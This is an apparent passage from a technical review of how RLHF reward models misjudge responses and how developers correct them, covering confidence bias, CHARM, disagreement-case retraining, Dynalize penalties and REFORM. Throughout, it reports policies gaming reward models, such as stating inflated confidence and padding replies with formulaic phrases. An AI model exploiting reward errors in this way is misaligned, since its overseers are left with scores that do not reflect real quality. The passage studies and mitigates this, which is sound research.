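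ArmoRM, a widely used reward model, gave a higher score to the copy with an added high-confidence line for 97% of the good responses and 87% of the bad ones. Without the added lines, it scored the bad response above the good one in only 8% of pairs. That rose to 59% when the bad response had a high-confidence line and the good one had a low-confidence line.

The instruction in the prompt strengthened the effect. When the team removed it, ArmoRM preferred the confident copy of a bad response only 53% of the time, close to chance, but another reward model still preferred it 87% of the time.

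Leng and colleagues propose two changes to training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The first fine-tunes the reward model on pairs of identical responses with different confidence. For a response that people had chosen, the confident copy should score higher, and for one they had rejected, the unconfident copy should. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y_c,\text{high})-r(y_c,\text{low})\big)-\log\sigma\big(r(y_r,\text{low})-r(y_r,\text{high})\big)$$

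where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. In one reward model, this reduced the preference for confident copies from 94% to 38% on bad responses, and from 97% to 64% on good ones. The reward model became less fond of confidence in general, but it also began to distinguish between justified and unjustified confidence.

The second change leaves the reward model alone. The training code removes the confidence line, scores the remaining answer, and adjusts the result:

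$$r = r_0 + 2\,(r_0-\bar r)(c-0.5)$$

Here $r_0$ is the score without the line, $\bar r$ is a running average of such scores, and $c$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. High confidence raises the reward only for answers that score above average. With an average of 1, for example, an answer that scores 2 gets a reward of 2.8 if it states a confidence of 0.9, and 1.4 if it states 0.2. An answer that scores 0 gets −0.8 if it states 0.9, and 0.6 if it states 0.2.

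This formula has three weaknesses. The reward is linear in $c$, so the policy always does best by stating 0 or 10, even when its actual confidence is 7. The running average mixes prompts, so all answers to a prompt with a high score offset look good. If a wrong answer is over-scored, the formula rewards the policy for stating high confidence in it.

Both changes nevertheless reduced the calibration error, which here is the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The table gives results for Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA, where it answered directly, and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where it reasoned first. The AUC is the chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than an incorrect one, counting ties as half, so at 0.5 stated confidence separates correct from incorrect answers no better than chance.

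| Test and training method | Calibration error | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, standard PPO | 0.173 | 0.58 | 76.4% |
| CommonsenseQA, fine-tuned reward model | 0.121 | 0.56 | 77.1% |
| CommonsenseQA, adjusted reward | 0.046 | 0.58 | 77.0% |
| GSM8K, standard PPO | 0.257 | 0.52 | 73.9% |
| GSM8K, fine-tuned reward model | 0.191 | 0.55 | 77.0% |
| GSM8K, adjusted reward | 0.155 | 0.56 | 76.4% |

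The AUC barely moved, which suggests that the policy mostly learned to state lower numbers rather than to recognize its mistakes. A policy that is right 77% of the time and always states 8 out of 10 would have a calibration error of only 0.03. When the policy had to answer the GSM8K problems without reasoning, it got about 11% right, and its calibration error was at least 0.80 with either change.

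Increasing the weight in the formula from 0.5 to 2 cut the CommonsenseQA error from 0.155 to 0.046 but slightly lowered the score on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, from 14.7 to 13.7. Leng and colleagues checked confidence against answer keys and did not collect human ratings. Their second change also requires removing the confidence line, which isn't possible when the tone of the whole answer conveys the confidence.

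### Overrated source models

A bias may involve many small habits of wording that nobody has listed. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures bias by the language model that wrote the response. The researchers had five reward models score responses to 805 prompts, then compared each language model's average score with its Elo score from Chatbot Arena. The two generally rose together, but some language models scored far higher than their Elo scores justified. The most overrated was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model trained on preference pairs. Other overrated models had similar training, so they and the reward models may have learned the same patterns from shared data.

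The method compares two win rates for an overrated model O against a reference model R. The Elo formula turns the difference between their Elo scores into $P$, the share of human comparisons that O should win. The reward model's scores for the two models' responses to $N$ prompts, $s_i^O$ and $s_i^R$, imply a win rate of

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \sigma(s_i^O-s_i^R)$$

The Mismatch Degree is the gap between these win rates, divided by the largest gap possible:

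$$\mathrm{MD} = \frac{|\hat P-P|}{\max(P,\,1-P)}$$

The Mismatch Degree runs from 0 to 1. If O trails R by 100 Elo points, so that $P = 36\%$, and the reward model gives $\hat P = 85\%$, the Mismatch Degree is 0.49/0.64, or 0.77.

Next, the method finds a single offset $\Delta$ that makes the reward model's win rate match the Elo scores when added to all of O's scores:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \sigma(s_i^O+\Delta-s_i^R) = P$$

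The left side always rises with $\Delta$, so there is only one solution, which a computer can find by trial. If O had the same lead in every pair of the illustration, the solution would be

$$\Delta = \log\frac{0.36}{0.64}-\log\frac{0.85}{0.15} \approx -2.31$$

The developer then subtracts the offset from O's lead in each pair to determine which response counts as preferred. If O leads by 4.0 points in one pair and 1.5 in another, its corrected leads are 1.69 and −0.81. O's response stays preferred in the first pair, but R's becomes preferred in the second. The developer fine-tunes the reward model on the relabeled pairs.

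Fine-tuning on the new labels is necessary because the offset itself would cancel in policy training, where all the responses to a prompt come from the same policy. Fine-tuning trains the reward model to use features of the text that explain the new labels, and it can then use those features to score responses from any policy. Nobody has to judge the individual pairs, since the only human information in the labels is the difference between two Elo scores.

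### Results for five reward models

Zhu and colleagues used 20,000 prompts to compare Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, the overrated model, with GPT-4o-mini, the reference. GPT-4o-mini's Elo rating is 57 points higher, so Gemma should win 42% of comparisons. The most biased reward model, made by Skywork, had a Mismatch Degree of 0.639, which corresponds to a win rate of about 79% for Gemma.

The fine-tuned reward models were tested on RM-Bench, where the two answers in a pair often differ subtly and the styles range from terse to heavily formatted. As a control, each reward model was fine-tuned on the same pairs with labels derived from its own scores.

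| Reward model | Mismatch Degree | RM-Bench Chat, original | After fine-tuning, own labels | After fine-tuning, corrected labels | Change in RM-Bench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 0.639 | 68.7 | 68.9 | 73.9 | +1.6 |
| FsfairX | 0.554 | 62.5 | 63.1 | 64.5 | +0.8 |
| Mistral | 0.528 | 60.8 | 61.4 | 63.2 | +0.5 |
| GRM | 0.508 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | +1.1 |
| BTRM | 0.162 | 60.0 | 58.5 | 60.2 | −0.3 |

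The last column compares the corrected version with the original. The most biased reward model's Chat score rose by 5.2 points, while the least biased model's score hardly changed. Compared with the control, however, BTRM gained 1.7 points on Chat, about as much as Mistral. On the benchmark's hard pairs, accuracy rose for two of the five reward models and fell for the other three.

Zhu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.747 between the Mismatch Degree and the improvement across 11 pairs of language models. With so few pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.93. The Skywork reward model scored every pair, so the result doesn't show which reward models would benefit. The six pairs that included Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO had high mismatches and gained 1.2 points on average, compared with 0.4 for the other five. Among those six, a higher mismatch hardly predicted a larger gain. A developer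 could use the measure to find a badly overrated model, but probably not to choose between two such models.

One offset may not suit every kind of prompt. When GPT-5 sorted the prompts into six categories, the Mismatch Degree ranged from 0.322 for mathematics and reasoning to 0.894 for factual questions, where the reward model's scores implied a win rate of about 94% for Gemma. Using a separate offset for each category raised the RM-Bench average from 69.9 to 72.3, while a single offset raised it to 71.4. But if every category has to match the same overall Elo difference, separate offsets will also remove any real advantage a model has in one category.

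To test the effect on a policy, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO, once on labels from the original Skywork reward model and once on labels from the corrected one. On IFEval, which uses a program to check whether responses follow instructions, the share of instructions followed rose from 72.1% to 74.5% with the corrected labels, but only to 72.3% with the original ones. The share of prompts with every instruction followed exactly rose from 56.75% to 57.67%, or five more of the benchmark's 541 prompts. No people rated the trained policies, and following checkable instructions is only a small part of what people want from a chatbot.

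### Whether the correction goes too far

The Elo scores and the reward scores come from different prompts. Chatbot Arena users write their own, while the 20,000 prompts in the experiment came from existing preference datasets. If Gemma really does better on the dataset prompts, the correction turns some of its deserved wins into losses. Bai and colleagues had already found that a change of prompts can account for much of a gap between predicted and actual Elo scores. Zhu and colleagues point out that the AlpacaEval ranking, based on the 805 prompts they used to measure the bias, has a 98% correlation with Chatbot Arena. But two rankings can correlate highly across many models and still differ greatly for one of them. AlpacaEval's own judge, a language model, gave Gemma a win rate of 72.4% and GPT-4o-mini only 50.7%. Either that judge shares the reward models' bias, or Gemma is better on the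 AlpacaEval prompts.

A developer could find out by having people compare the two models' responses to 200 of the prompts used for relabeling, which is easily enough to distinguish a 42% win rate from a 79% one.

The Mismatch Degree also picks up errors unrelated to the source model. Suppose people prefer O in 70% of comparisons, and the reward model ranks the responses sensibly but spreads its scores too widely, so it predicts 85%. The Mismatch Degree is 0.21, even though the reward model has no bias toward O. Fitting a temperature first would reduce this problem. An overly wide spread can't explain the Gemma result, however, because there the reward model favors the model that people like less.

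Elo scores also reflect voters' taste for length and style, so matching them can bring that taste into the reward model. Zhu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the Skywork reward model directly on about 55,000 real Chatbot Arena votes, but its Mismatch Degree fell only to 0.459 and its RM-Bench average dropped from 69.9 to 60.4. CHARM reduced the mismatch to 0.03, but that figure comes from the same two models that supplied the training pairs. Zhu and colleagues also report closer agreement with Elo scores for two language models they had not used in the correction, which is better evidence that the reward model learned something general.

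The labels show the clearest sign of possible overcorrection. Before the correction, preferred responses contained 357 emoji and rejected ones 150, a ratio of 2.38. Afterward, they contained 193 and 313, a ratio the paper gives as 0.61. The ratio for bold text fell from 1.24 to 0.87. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that the correction works on style features without anyone having to name them. But if most of the emoji came from Gemma, they would end up mainly in rejected responses because Gemma now loses more often. The reward model could then learn that emoji make an answer worse, even though voters were never asked whether they do. The ratio for length stayed at about 1.05, so the method did not correct for length, a feature on which the two models presumably differed little.

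The relabeling can also create new under-scored responses, because it reverses every pair in which the overrated model's lead is smaller than the offset, including pairs in which that model's answer was better. Even a correct win rate for the whole set doesn't show which pairs the reward model misjudged, so people have to compare the responses to find them.

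## Finding disagreement cases among the policy's own outputs and retraining on them

To find the individual responses that a reward model misjudges, a developer can have people rate a sample of the policy's outputs, pick out the largest differences between rating and score, and retrain the reward model on them. One round takes eight steps:

1. Sample several responses to each of a random set of prompts from the current checkpoint, and have people rate them without seeing the scores.
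2. Convert the reward scores to the human scale, with a conversion fitted to other ratings.
3. Subtract each converted score from the human rating. A large negative difference suggests an over-scored response, and a large positive one an under-scored response.
4. Take the most extreme cases from both ends.
5. Have new raters judge these responses again, along with other responses to the same prompts.
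6. Turn the confirmed cases into training pairs.
7. Retrain the reward model on these pairs together with ordinary comparisons.
8. Train a policy against the new reward model and repeat the measurement on fresh outputs.

Step 3 can give misleading results when the converted scores for a prompt are all too high or too low by a similar amount. If the scores of all four responses to a tax question are 1.5 points too high, all four look over-scored even if the reward model ranked them perfectly. Subtracting each prompt's average difference between converted scores and human ratings first leaves only the relative errors.

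*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chat model in production, describes a useful routine for step 8. People compare responses from the new and old models side by side, and the team also reports how often its reward models prefer the new one. The team samples conversations for this evaluation separately from those for training. If the reward models' win rate rises but the human win rate doesn't, the policy is probably exploiting errors that the last round missed.

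### Why disagreements shrink on re-rating

The difference between a human rating $h$ and a converted score $m$ has two parts:

$$h - m = (t-m) + \varepsilon$$

As before, $t$ is the average rating from an unlimited pool of raters and $\varepsilon$ is rater noise, so $t-m$ is the reward model's error with its sign reversed. Picking the most extreme differences selects for both reward-model error and rater noise. Some responses are flagged because the reward model misjudged them, and others because they got an unusually harsh or generous rater.

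If the two parts are independent and normally distributed with means of 0, the formula from the best-of-16 example gives the expected error behind an observed difference $D$:

$$\mathbb{E}[t-m \mid h-m=D] = D\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(t-m)}{\mathrm{Var}(t-m)+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}$$

If the variances are equal, the fraction is one half. New raters' deviations average 0, so we should expect half of an extreme disagreement to disappear when they rate the same response.

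Suppose the reward model's error and the rater noise each have a standard deviation of 0.8, and a developer collects one rating for each of 2,000 outputs. The 100 most over-scored outputs will have ratings about 2.3 below their scores on average. When new people rate those outputs, the average gap will be about 1.2, so retraining on the first ratings would teach the reward model a good deal of rater noise.

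Averaging three ratings for every output would raise the fraction to three quarters, but it would take 6,000 ratings. Rating everything once and then collecting three new ratings for each of the 200 flagged responses and its partner takes only 3,200. The partners need new ratings too, because a developer who picks the best-rated response as a partner tends to pick one that had a generous rater.

Rater noise can easily be this large. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019), people picked the best of four texts, so chance agreement was 25%. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with the hired labelers on only 46% of summaries of Reddit posts and 38% of story continuations meant to sound positive.

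The new raters shouldn't know which responses were flagged, or they may look for faults. Mixing in some unflagged responses helps hide this. The final average should also exclude the first ratings, since they contain the noise that got the responses flagged.

The same effect can make retraining look successful when it isn't. If the difference on the flagged responses was −2.3 before retraining and is −1.2 afterward, when measured against new ratings, the reward model may not have improved. A fair comparison scores the same responses with the old and new reward models and uses the new ratings for both. It also includes some confirmed cases that the developer kept out of training, because a reward model can memorize the cases it was trained on.

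### Turning cases into training pairs

A reward model that trains on comparisons can train on a mis-scored response only if it is paired with another response to the same prompt. An over-scored response becomes the rejected one in a pair with a better response that the reward model scored lower, and an under-scored response becomes the chosen one in a pair with a worse response that the reward model scored higher.

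The table shows four invented answers to "Can I machine-wash a wool sweater?"

| Answer | Converted score | First rating | Difference | New rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Six assured steps under headings, one of them a hot wash | 4.6 | 2.4 | −2.2 | 2.9 |
| B. "Yes, on a cold wool cycle. Dry it flat." | 2.5 | 4.6 | +2.1 | 4.1 |
| C. A sound but wordy paragraph | 3.5 | 3.8 | +0.3 | 3.6 |
| D. "It depends on the sweater." | 2.4 | 2.2 | −0.2 | 2.1 |

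The reward model scores A too high and B too low, and by the new ratings it has three pairs in the wrong order. Choosing C over A corrects A's score, choosing B over C corrects B's, and choosing B over A corrects both. D should not become the chosen answer in a pair with A, because people still prefer A to D even though A's score is much too high.

Pairs that the reward model ranks in the wrong order have a strong effect on its training. With the standard loss, the gradient with respect to the score difference is about seven times as large when the rejected response leads by 2 points of raw reward as when the chosen response leads by 2.

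If every over-scored response in the new data is long and has headings, the reward model can fit the data by marking down length and headings rather than the actual fault. The response paired with a flagged one should therefore resemble it in everything except the fault, so C is a better partner for A than B. It also helps to include pairs in which the longer response is better.

### Where to find under-scored responses

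A random sample of the current policy's outputs will contain few under-scored responses, because training has made them rare. Suppose 5% of the starting model's responses are of a kind that is as good as the rest, but that the reward model scores 0.5 too low. With $\beta = 0.1$, their share under the optimal policy falls to about 0.04%, and a sample of 1,000 outputs would have a 70% chance of containing none. These numbers are illustrative, and a real policy may not get that close to the optimum. Developers who filter outputs by reward score before sending them to raters make the problem worse, because the filter removes the under-scored responses they need.

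The candidates have to come from elsewhere:

- **Earlier checkpoints.** These still write kinds of answers that training later suppressed. Bai and colleagues deployed several snapshots at once, from different points in training and different rounds, because they expected RLHF to narrow the range of the policy's outputs.
- **Other language models.** Their habits differ from those that the reward model has come to favor.
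- **People.** Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to compose conversations with an ideal assistant. Crowdworkers preferred their best policy to the writers about 57% of the time, which leaves many cases where the human text won. If the reward model disagrees with the crowdworkers on those, the human text may be under-scored.

Developers can also change what they ask raters to do. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers pick the more harmful of two responses, which produced no examples of an excellent reply to a harmful request. The team planned to ask for the best response instead, so that the reward model could learn to give high scores to replies that explain why a request is harmful and try to talk the person out of it.

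Raising the reward model's score for an under-scored response helps directly only if the policy can still write that response. The starting model can produce the answers that earlier checkpoints wrote, so a new training run from that model can make them common again. A human-written answer may be so unlikely under any checkpoint that reinforcement learning never samples it. In that case, the correction helps only if it also raises the reward model's scores for similar answers that the policy does write.

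### Why ordinary comparisons must stay in the mix

If a developer retrains a reward model only on pairs it ordered incorrectly, the model can fit all the training data by reversing every judgment. A model that originally ordered 75% of ordinary pairs correctly would then order only 25% of them correctly.

Including ordinary data keeps the new reward model from simply reversing the old model's rankings. If the old model ranks 7,500 of 10,000 ordinary pairs correctly, adding 1,000 of its confirmed mistakes leaves it right on 68% of the total. The new model then does best by keeping most of the old rankings and learning which features mark the exceptions. With 5,000 mistakes added, the old model is right on exactly half the pairs, so its rankings no longer predict which response is better in the training set. The right proportion depends on the data, but confirmed mistakes should be a clear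 minority.

Even a modest share of disagreement cases in the training data distorts the predicted probabilities. In the mixture with 1,000 mistakes, the old model's ranking is correct on 68% of pairs, compared with 75% of ordinary pairs, so the retrained model will tend to be underconfident. The developer should refit the temperature on a random sample of comparisons after retraining.

### Fresh labels during training, 2019 and 2022

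Early RLHF projects retrained on comparisons of the policy's latest outputs without selecting disagreement cases. Ziegler and colleagues tested whether this was better than labeling everything at the start. For one summarizer, they collected 60,000 labels on the original language model's outputs and trained the reward model once. For another, they collected 60,000 labels while the policy was training and trained the reward model 20 times, each time on all the labels collected so far.

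Labelers preferred the summarizer trained with fresh labels in 64% of comparisons on Reddit posts (71% according to the paper's introduction) and 65% on news articles. But results varied a lot between runs, which weakens this evidence. In the same set of comparisons, labelers preferred a policy trained on 30,000 fresh labels to one trained on 60,000 in 60% of cases on Reddit posts. When the task was to continue a story in a given style, fresh labels made no difference, perhaps because a few thousand labels were enough.

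Continuous labeling also made quality control harder. By the time the labeling company spotted a careless worker, the reward model had often already trained on some of that person's labels. Ziegler and colleagues recommended working in batches, which means collecting labels, training the reward model, freezing it while the policy trains, and then collecting labels on the new policy's outputs. Batches also leave time for new raters to confirm cases.

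About once a week, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers talk to their best policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies. They expected the new data to help most with high-scoring responses, where they had few comparisons and the scores were least reliable.

They then compared two policies of 52 billion parameters in a controlled test, each trained with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on about 44,000 comparisons of responses from the original models. The other was trained on the same number, divided equally between the original models, best-of-n sampling and the weekly RLHF policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture. The amount of data can't explain this result, but the prompts might, since each policy trained partly on prompts from its own reward model's data.

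### Repeated rounds in simulation

Neither project shows how overoptimization changes from round to round. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied this in a simulation, using a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of raters. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labeled them, and a new reward model was trained on the labeled pairs. The main comparisons used eight random seeds.

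In the first round, the gold reward fell below its starting level once the policy had moved a KL distance of about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance whichever way the team combined the data. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially at KL distances between 50 and 200. Using only the latest comparisons did somewhat worse but still much better than the first round with no more data, so fresh outputs helped even without a larger dataset.

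Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. The reward models' small size may partly explain the early plateau, since the larger of the two sizes did better.

Restarting each new policy from the original fine-tuned model was most reliable. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued training the previous round's policy, it often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization, even with a better reward model. They attribute this to the policy's outputs having become too uniform. Restarting should matter most for good responses that the old reward model under-scored, because a policy that has almost stopped writing them gives the new reward model little to reinforce.

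The gold model's labels had none of the rater noise that makes confirmation necessary, so rounds with human raters would probably gain less from the same number of comparisons.

Other recent methods also update the reward model or policy frequently without asking people. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), a policy can learn after every 64 choices made by a simulated rater. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) describes updating the reward model by comparing the policy's outputs before and after each round, and reports large gains on automatic chat benchmarks. Such comparisons can't be relied on to correct over-scoring, because if the later output counts as the better one, a flattering phrase that the policy picked up during the round will appear in the preferred output.

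Retraining a reward model on new outputs may help less than reweighting old comparisons if the new labels are poor. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives more weight to old comparisons that resemble the current policy's outputs. Policies trained this way had higher win rates than those whose reward models were retrained on new outputs with synthetic labels. However, the team had to implement the competing method itself, and its implementation may not have been the best possible.

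### Human and machine labels in Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, provide the best evidence on how much human judgment adds when developers search for a reward model's mistakes. In each of eight rounds, they tested the current reward model on preference pairs that people had labeled carefully, then searched a pool of public preference pairs for ones similar to those the model got wrong.

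The number of similar pairs added depended on $p$, the probability that the reward model gave to the response people had chosen. A wrong prediction added eight pairs, and a correct one added $8(1-p)$, rounded up, which is four pairs at $p = 0.6$ and one at $p = 0.95$. Language models labeled the new pairs after seeing similar examples with human labels.

The team repeated the eight rounds without human labels, so only language models and the current reward model decided which pairs to keep or reverse. The table shows the reward models' average benchmark scores.

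| After | No curation | Language models and reward model only | With human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting data | 70.0 | 70.5 | 73.0 |
| Round 1 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 77.0 |
| Round 4 | 71.0 | 72.0 | 79.0 |
| Round 8 | 72.2 | 74.5 | 83.0 |

A separate experiment on the first round had a similar result. Using only language models to select pairs raised the average by 0.1 points, while using people raised it by 2.3 points.

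The gain from human labels depended on how the annotators worked. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the reward model's score from 71.0 to 71.4. With notes on what a good answer to that request should contain, the score reached 72.1. When they also had to check facts with a search engine and have code run, it reached 74.2. Each method was tested on a different group of pairs, and without curation these groups produced scores up to 0.6 points apart, so the smallest gain may be chance. The largest gain is too big to be chance and suggests that raters who confirm disagreement cases need time and tools. Liu and colleagues estimate that a labeled pair cost between $0.10 and $0.70.

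People also checked the later, automatic stage, in which reward models decided which existing labels to keep and which to reverse. When an older Skywork reward model made the decisions, people agreed with 69% of the kept labels and only 57% of the reversed ones. When the decisions came from two reward models from the human-guided rounds, one of them trained only on human-verified pairs, people agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones. A reward model can therefore help correct labels, but it should first be trained on similar cases that people have checked.

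The team searched existing datasets rather than the outputs of a policy in training, so the search would miss a trick that a policy had just learned. The team also trained policies but had no people rate them. One based on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks with a new reward model and 34.4 with the better of two older ones. The method also treats every mistake as a misordered pair, and the results don't separate pairs in which one response scored too high from pairs in which one scored too low.

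### Penalties that change during training

Retraining takes time, and the policy can learn new tricks before the next round. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, correct the reward while the policy trains. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent responses, labeled as scoring above or below the average for their prompt. It looks for a flaw that the higher-scoring responses share and writes a description of it. A smaller language model then checks every new response for all the flaws on the list, and the reward becomes

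$$r(x,y) - 0.5 \times (\text{number of listed flaws in } y)$$

If a response scores 1.2 but has two listed flaws, the penalties reduce its score to 0.2, which is lower than the 0.7 of a response with no listed flaws. A penalty is removed from the list when the policy's sampled responses no longer show that flaw.

The team tested the method, called Dynalize, on counseling replies and short stories. The counseling reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences, and the story reward model on readers' preferences. Without penalties, the policies ended up starting about 60% of counseling replies with "Okay" and using the word "galactic" in nearly every story, whatever the prompt.

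| Test and training method | Best checkpoint | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Counseling (1 to 6), reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counseling (1 to 6), with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories (0 to 100), reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories (0 to 100), with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Language models gave all these scores, and Baldo and colleagues report no human check of the penalties, the smaller model's judgments or the final responses. The model that wrote the penalties also graded the results. The penalties also improved the counseling results when two other language models graded them, so a simple bias toward the grader's own penalties is unlikely, but all three models may share biases that patients and psychologists don't have. The largest gain, 1.14 points, was on a criterion that lowers scores for repeated phrases and formulaic replies, which is similar to what the penalties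 do. The average gain on the other four criteria was about 0.3.

Some of the penalties are questionable. One applies to replies that spend three or more sentences restating what the patient said before asking a question, and another to questions that offer two interpretations to choose from. Counselors often restate a patient's words on purpose, and the psychologists whose preferences trained the reward model may have valued this. If so, the first penalty makes the scores of good replies too low.

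The method also can't find responses that were under-scored to begin with, because it instructs the language model to look only for flaws in higher-scoring responses and to leave out good qualities.

Human checks of similar results have been mildly reassuring. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), four language models preferred a trained policy to its starting model in 57–62% of comparisons. A majority of human annotators preferred the trained policy in 50.7% of comparisons and the starting model in 8.7%, with ties in the rest. Excluding ties, the trained policy wins 85% of the human verdicts and 83% of the language models' majority verdicts. This suggests that the annotators mostly saw smaller differences than the language models did, rather than opposite ones. But the test was small, the annotators weren't experts, and agreement in one project doesn't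 validate a list of penalties in another.

A developer could check each penalty directly with little effort by taking 50 pairs of responses to the same prompt whose ranking the penalty reversed, and asking psychologists which response in each pair they prefer. If they usually prefer the one that ranked higher without the penalty, the penalty should be removed.

Baldo and colleagues also retrained the counseling reward model on the flaws the penalties had uncovered. They added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000. In each new pair, the chosen response had none of the listed flaws and the rejected one had at least one. Accuracy on held-out comparisons rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%. A policy trained against the new reward model improved and then got worse, as before.

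They describe the flaws in this second run as mostly different, although stacked questions and long restatements appear on both lists. One new flaw was that the policy had begun to write replies that were much too short, such as a bare "Night." Many of the original penalties were for padding, so the retrained reward model may have learned to score short replies highly.

This result doesn't show that retraining on human-confirmed cases would fail. No person labeled the new pairs, and there was only one round. Every chosen response also had to be in the top quarter of the old reward model's scores, which excluded under-scored responses.

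### The missing test of under-scored cases

None of these studies measures how much it helps retraining to add human-rated responses that the reward model scored too low. Ziegler et al., Bai et al. and Wolf et al. collected comparisons mainly from current policies, which seldom write such responses. Shang et al. do distinguish scores that are too low from scores that are too high, but their language-model experiments used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the source of true preferences and a GPT model to judge the trained policies.

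A suitable experiment would retrain copies of one reward model on equal numbers of added pairs: ordinary comparisons for one copy, confirmed over-scored cases for another, under-scored cases for a third, and an even mixture for a fourth. People would then rate a policy trained against each copy. The theory predicts that over-scored cases will usually help more, and that under-scored cases will matter most on prompts where the reward model scores the best available answer too low. Until someone runs this experiment, developers have to guess how much of their rating budget to spend looking for under-scored cases.

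## Generating over-scored and under-scored responses to train on

Finding a reward model's mistakes by rating the policy's outputs takes many ratings. If one response in 200 were badly over-scored, for example, people would have to rate about 200,000 responses to find 1,000 such cases. Some kinds of over-scored text also appear only late in training, when the policy already writes them often, and under-scored responses become rarer as training continues. Developers can instead generate over-scored and under-scored responses on purpose and retrain the reward model on them before a policy learns to exploit its errors.

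Generated responses have no human ratings, so developers need another way to tell whether a response's score is too high or too low. The methods REFORM, Adv-RM and RRM infer the quality of a response from how they obtained it. REFORM, for instance, treats a response as bad if it comes from a model trained to write bad answers.

### Steering responses toward the wrong score

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, describe REFORM, which generates both over-scored and under-scored responses. For an under-scored response, it starts with a language model aligned with people's preferences, whose answers should be good. The model writes one token at a time. At each step, REFORM takes the five tokens that the aligned model considers most likely, adds each one to the response so far, and has the reward model score the result. It then favors the token with the highest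 value of

$$-\,r_\theta(x,[y_{<i},v]) + \alpha\log\pi_{\text{good}}(v\mid x,y_{<i})$$

Here $y_{<i}$ is the response so far, $v$ is the candidate token, $\pi_{\text{good}}$ is the aligned model, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight fluency gets. (The paper prints the formula with a sign that would favor unlikely tokens, but its code favors likely ones.)

Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$ and the answer so far is "Put a drop of oil on the". The aligned model gives "hinge" a probability of 60% and "squeaky" 10%. The reward model scores the text 1.2 with "hinge" and −0.4 with "squeaky". The formula gives −1.46 for "hinge" and −0.75 for "squeaky", so REFORM favors "squeaky", which lowers the reward score but keeps the advice sound.

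To generate an over-scored response, REFORM reverses both parts. It takes tokens from a model trained on the same preferences with the chosen and rejected labels swapped, so the response should be bad, and it favors tokens that raise the reward score.

The reward model learned to score complete responses, so its scores for unfinished ones only roughly predict the final score. Restricting the choice to five tokens keeps the text readable. With ten or more, REFORM found more over-scored responses, but they were harder to read.

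A generated response counts as over-scored or under-scored only if its score puts it on the wrong side of the original pair. The table shows invented answers to "How do I stop a door from squeaking?"

| Answer | Origin | Reward score |
|---|---|---|
| "Oil the hinges, then swing the door a few times." | Chosen by raters | 2.5 |
| "Doors can squeak for many reasons." | Rejected by raters | −0.5 |
| "Drop of oil on the squeaky bit, the hinge. Swing it about." | Aligned model, steered toward low scores | −1.1 |
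| "Rinse the hinges with salt water daily, as leading joiners recommend." | Model trained on swapped labels, steered toward high scores | 2.9 |

The curt but sound answer scores below the rejected response, so it becomes the chosen response in a new pair with "Doors can squeak for many reasons." The salt-water answer scores above the chosen response, so it becomes the rejected response in a pair with "Oil the hinges." If the curt answer had scored 0, REFORM would have discarded it, even though 0 is 2.5 points below the score of an equally useful answer.

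Pathmanathan and Huang generate variants for only 5% of the training pairs. They pick the pairs with the lowest loss, where the reward model scores the chosen response furthest above the rejected one, and cite earlier evidence that such pairs strongly influence what a reward model learns. The raters' labels on these pairs are probably also more reliable than average. But a large score gap makes the filter harder to pass, so only severe errors qualify. The selection also leaves out pairs with similar scores, where reward models often make ordinary mistakes.

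They then add the new pairs to the original data and train a new reward model from scratch.

### Results with REFORM

The experiments used 42,537 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and about 75,000 from BeaverTails, a dataset focused on safety. The reward models were based on Mistral 7B. The table shows how often they ranked ordinary test pairs correctly.

| Training of the reward model | Anthropic data | BeaverTails |
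|---|---|---|
| Original pairs only | 63.28% | 68.75% |
| Original and generated pairs, from scratch | 62.69% | 67.01% |
| Original model fine-tuned on generated pairs only | – | 51.51% |
| The same, with a penalty for changing its internal representations | – | 52.32% |

With 512 test pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the small drops in the second row could be chance. The drop to about 51% is far too large to be chance, and it shows the danger of training on a reward model's mistakes without including ordinary comparisons.

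The two training sets grew by 4,253 and 7,390 pairs. That is almost exactly two for every selected pair, which is the most REFORM can produce. Either every generated response passed the filter or these counts come from before filtering. The second seems more likely, because REFORM failed to find an over-scored variant for some test prompts.

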